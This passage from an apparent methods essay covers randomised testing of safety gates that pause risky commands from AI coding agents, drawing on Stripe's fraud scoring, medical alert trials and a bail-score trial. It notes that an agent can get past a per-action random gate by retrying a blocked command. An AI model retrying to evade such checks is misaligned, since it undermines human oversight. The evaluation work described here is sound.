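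Letting through a flat 5% of the payments that would otherwise be blocked wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore lowers the chance of letting a payment through as its score rises, and weights each payment it lets through by one divided by that chance. The table extends Manapat's example by assuming that fraud makes up 60% of payments scoring 50 to 75 and about 93% of those scoring above 75.

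| Blocked payments | Let through at a flat 5% | Of these, fraudulent | Let through at 10% or 1% | Of these, fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 scoring 50 to 75 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| 60,000 scoring above 75 | 3,000 | 2,800 | 600 | 560 |
| All | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 2,960 |

Both schemes give the same estimate, since 2,400 × 10 + 560 × 100 is also 80,000. But the sloping scheme lets through about a quarter less fraud and collects twice as many records near the threshold, where the company is least certain. The records show, for example, that raising the threshold to 75 would release about 16,000 honest payments and 24,000 fraudulent ones. Manapat points out that a company can use one such log to test any number of new thresholds and models, while an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions it runs.

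The slope can also be too steep. If the company lets through one payment in 10,000 at a score of 100, that payment gets a weight of 10,000. Stripe's first running estimates covered 90 days and jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that window. Manapat suggests treating the scheme as a budget, such as $10,000 a month of fraud let through on purpose, which the team should spend where it learns the most.

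### Why loosening costs more to test

Stripe has to let some fraud happen to learn about it. Testing a stricter gate is easier because the random draw pauses actions that the agent would otherwise have run. With log A's agent, a 5% draw would interrupt 150 flagged sessions. If pausing cut the harm rate in those sessions from 4% to 2%, the experiment would prevent about three harms.

Now suppose the gate already pauses all 3,000 flagged sessions, and the team randomly lets the agent continue in 150 of them. At the same harm rates, this experiment would cause about three harms that the gate would have prevented. Stripe also warns customers who write their own fraud rules that rules allowing more payments are harder to evaluate.

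A pause is usually only an inconvenience, but it can sometimes cause harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of warnings in medical software, mentions an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays to treatment. A team that starts pausing at random should therefore watch for harm in the paused sessions too.

The team can test a looser gate with less risk by letting through only commands whose damage it can undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests checkpoints and rollback for an agent's other actions as well as its code changes. Few teams would want to test allowing commands such as deleting a customer database. The team can exclude these from the draw, but it will then have no evidence about allowing them.

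### What to randomise

The random draw can apply to a single action, a whole session, a user or an organisation. Larger units capture more of a gate's effects, but a team has fewer of them to randomise.

| Unit of randomisation | Retries after a refusal | Approvers' fatigue | Effects between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | No | No | No |
| Session | Yes | Only within a session | No |
| User | Yes | Yes | Only among one user's sessions |
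| Organisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the organisation |

A separate draw for every action doesn't work when the agent retries. If each attempt at a blocked command has an independent 5% chance of going through, an agent that tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The experiment then measures a gate that agents can get past by retrying, which is not the one anyone proposes to install. Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so Manapat advises making one decision for the whole checkout session. An agent gate can likewise use one draw per session and apply it to every flagged command.

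Randomising by session still gives each user a mixture of gated and ungated work, so they see fewer prompts than they would with the gate always on. Assigning each user to one version for several weeks captures the full effect of fatigue and any change in the work they give the agent. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* tested warnings about blood thinners this way, randomising 134 prescribers instead of their individual prescriptions.

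Randomising whole organisations also captures the effects users have on each other when they share servers and databases. Price, Davies and colleagues (2017) randomised whole medical practices in *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support*. One group received 40 extra prescribing alerts for 16 weeks, and the other kept its usual alerts. The drawback is that estimates are noisier when sessions in the same organisation are correlated. With 20 organisations of 5,000 sessions each and a correlation of only 0.01, 100,000 sessions provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

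Whatever unit is randomised, the analyst should compare the full groups as they were randomly assigned. Yan's experiment with permission designs shows how a narrower comparison can mislead. Among the unrequested actions that people were asked about, the approval rate was 27 percentage points higher for people who had set their own rules than for people who decided on each action individually. But people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action were not asked about it, so the answers came from the more willing people. The gap was 20 points across all unrequested actions.

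A team that only wants to move a threshold can randomise only the sessions that the old and new thresholds would treat differently. To test the earlier proposal to lower a gate's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the team could pause a random half of the sessions whose riskiest command scores between those values. This would measure the effect directly, with weights no larger than 2. The team would not need to assume anything about how harm varies with the score, but it would learn nothing about a threshold of 0.4.

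A gate can also run silently, recording its decision on every action without stopping any. By itself, this gives much the same information as replaying the gate on old records, but it is more useful inside a trial. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, doctors of some patients with acute kidney injury saw a pop-up prompt to reconsider certain drugs. For control patients, the software logged the alert without showing it, so the researchers knew which of these patients would have triggered it.

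In the running example, a silent gate would let the analyst compare flagged sessions across the two groups. Per 100,000 sessions in each group, the difference is still 60 harms, but the random variation comes from 180 harms in total instead of 340, so the trial would need only about half as many sessions. As with replay, the match holds only up to the first flag in each session. The analyst should still compare the unflagged sessions separately, in case the gate affects them too.

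### What to record

Random draws are of little use if the log omits how the system made them. For each flagged action, a team needs to store:

- The gate's version, its score, the verdict it reached and what it did after the draw. Stripe keeps the original decision and the selected one in separate columns, because they differ whenever the draw reverses a block.
- The probability of acting at that moment. If the team later changes the curve that turns scores into probabilities, it can't reliably work out the old weights from the scores.
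- What the approver saw, including the wording of the request and the number of earlier prompts, and how the person answered. In Yan's study, the people who approved every action agreed to 88% of requests to phone an airport but only 21% of requests to post publicly that the user was travelling. An average approval rate hides such differences.
- The command as the agent first proposed it, and everything that followed, including retries, other routes to the same result and commands that the user ran by hand.

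A log can easily lose the original proposal. In the blood-thinner trial, when an alert led a prescriber to correct an order, the record system kept only the corrected version. The researchers had to redesign the system to save each order when it triggered the alert.

Harm can also take time to appear. Cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge, so Manapat waits about 60 days before treating a payment's outcome as known. A team should follow gated and ungated sessions for the same length of time, or the group with the shorter follow-up will look safer.

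### Combining a small experiment with replay

Experiments tend to be small because randomising inconveniences users. Ordinary logs are large but confounded. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies how to combine experimental data with ordinary logs to compare language models. It adds replay as a third source of data, in which each candidate model writes new outputs for stored contexts.

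Let r(x, m) be the average score that output m receives in context x in the experiment. Their theorem gives the value of model a in that context as

q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on x

Replay shows what a model would write, which can then be scored using the experiment's results. Suppose readers in the experiment give short summaries an average score of 0.8 and long ones 0.6. If one model writes a short summary 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, their expected scores are 0.78 and 0.66. In an ordinary log, readers who like long summaries might choose the second model and rate it highly, making it look better than it is for everyone else.

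The ordinary log doesn't appear in the formula. It can make the estimate of r more precise, but the comparison is valid without it, and a larger log can't replace the experiment. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The experiment assigns models at random, in contexts that represent the intended users.
- Replay produces outputs as often as live use would, and only outputs of kinds that the experiment has scored.
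- The model affects the score only through its output, and users judge a given output in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model.
- Once the context and the model are fixed, nothing hidden about the user affects the output.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, and under these assumptions the experiment could estimate their average values without replay. Replay makes the estimates more efficient, because a score for one model's output also helps estimate the value of any other model that would write something similar.

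Jin and Syrgkanis tested six estimators on real model outputs, but they constructed the logs and experiments by resampling those outputs. In a summarisation test with 48 news articles and 20 models, they measured regret, the average loss from choosing the recommended model instead of the best one for each article. With 2,000 logged records and 20 randomised ones, regret was 0.0170 using the randomised records alone and 0.0128 using a method that pools both. With 200 randomised records, using them alone gave slightly lower regret than pooling, 0.0121 compared with 0.0128. Making the log ten times larger lowered the pooled method's regret only to 0.0120.

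Using the log alone did almost as well as pooling in this test, so the log's confounding can't have distorted the choice of model much. Log C shows that a team can't count on that. On a coding benchmark, the best method depended on how success was defined. When the score mostly reflected a patch's size and focus, using the log only to learn a compact description of patches helped. Methods that used the logged outcomes did better once the weight on whether the fix worked exceeded about 25%.

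The assumption about hidden traits restricts the theorem to a single round, in which the model receives a context and writes one output. In a longer session, what the user knows affects their next message, which in turn affects the model's next output. Replaying the opening context can't reproduce this exchange or the user's response to a pause. Jin and Syrgkanis leave interactions over several rounds to future work. Randomising whole sessions and recording how they end avoids the problem, because real users then write the later messages.

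### A field test of an advisory rule

The Dane County bail scores, from which Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to extrapolate a better rule, come from one of the few randomised trials of a purely advisory safety rule. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout with the arrestee's risk scores and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to accept a signed promise to return. For odd-numbered cases, the judge decided without the printout. Only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group.

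The interim data count only each person's first case in the study.

| Interim result | Scores withheld | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signed promise, no cash bail | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

Cases where the judge saw the scores and recommendation hardly differ from cases where the judge didn't, although the 95% interval for the change in new crime runs from about 5 percentage points lower to 3 higher. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the scores improved the judge's decisions. Randomising whether the judge saw the advice made this comparison possible despite the selective labels. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing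 it and 75% after seeing it, a rise of 5.6 points before rounding, but the share of wrong decisions did not change. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results after two years of follow-up. Showing judges the scores changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge saw the scores, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. But 28% of people committed a new crime when the judge saw the scores and 27% when the judge didn't, and they found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

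Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations: the scores separated risky people from safe ones poorly, and bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would act differently because of bail. If the scores changed about 6% of decisions, and bail mattered to 5% of the people affected, new crime would change by roughly 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a change that small would take more than 300,000 cases in each group. A trial of a prompt that people usually approve may have the same problem.

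The trial randomised individual cases, so the same judge saw scores in some hearings and not in others. Imai and colleagues assume that seeing the scores in one case had no effect on decisions in another. If the judge had learned from the scores and applied that learning in every case, the measured effect would be too small. Randomising by judge would have avoided this problem but required many more judges.

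The county stopped randomising before it knew the result. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that all eligible defendants in custody would receive the scores from 3 January 2020. The final report came four years later. The county could have kept measuring the scores' effect by withholding them in a small random share of later cases.
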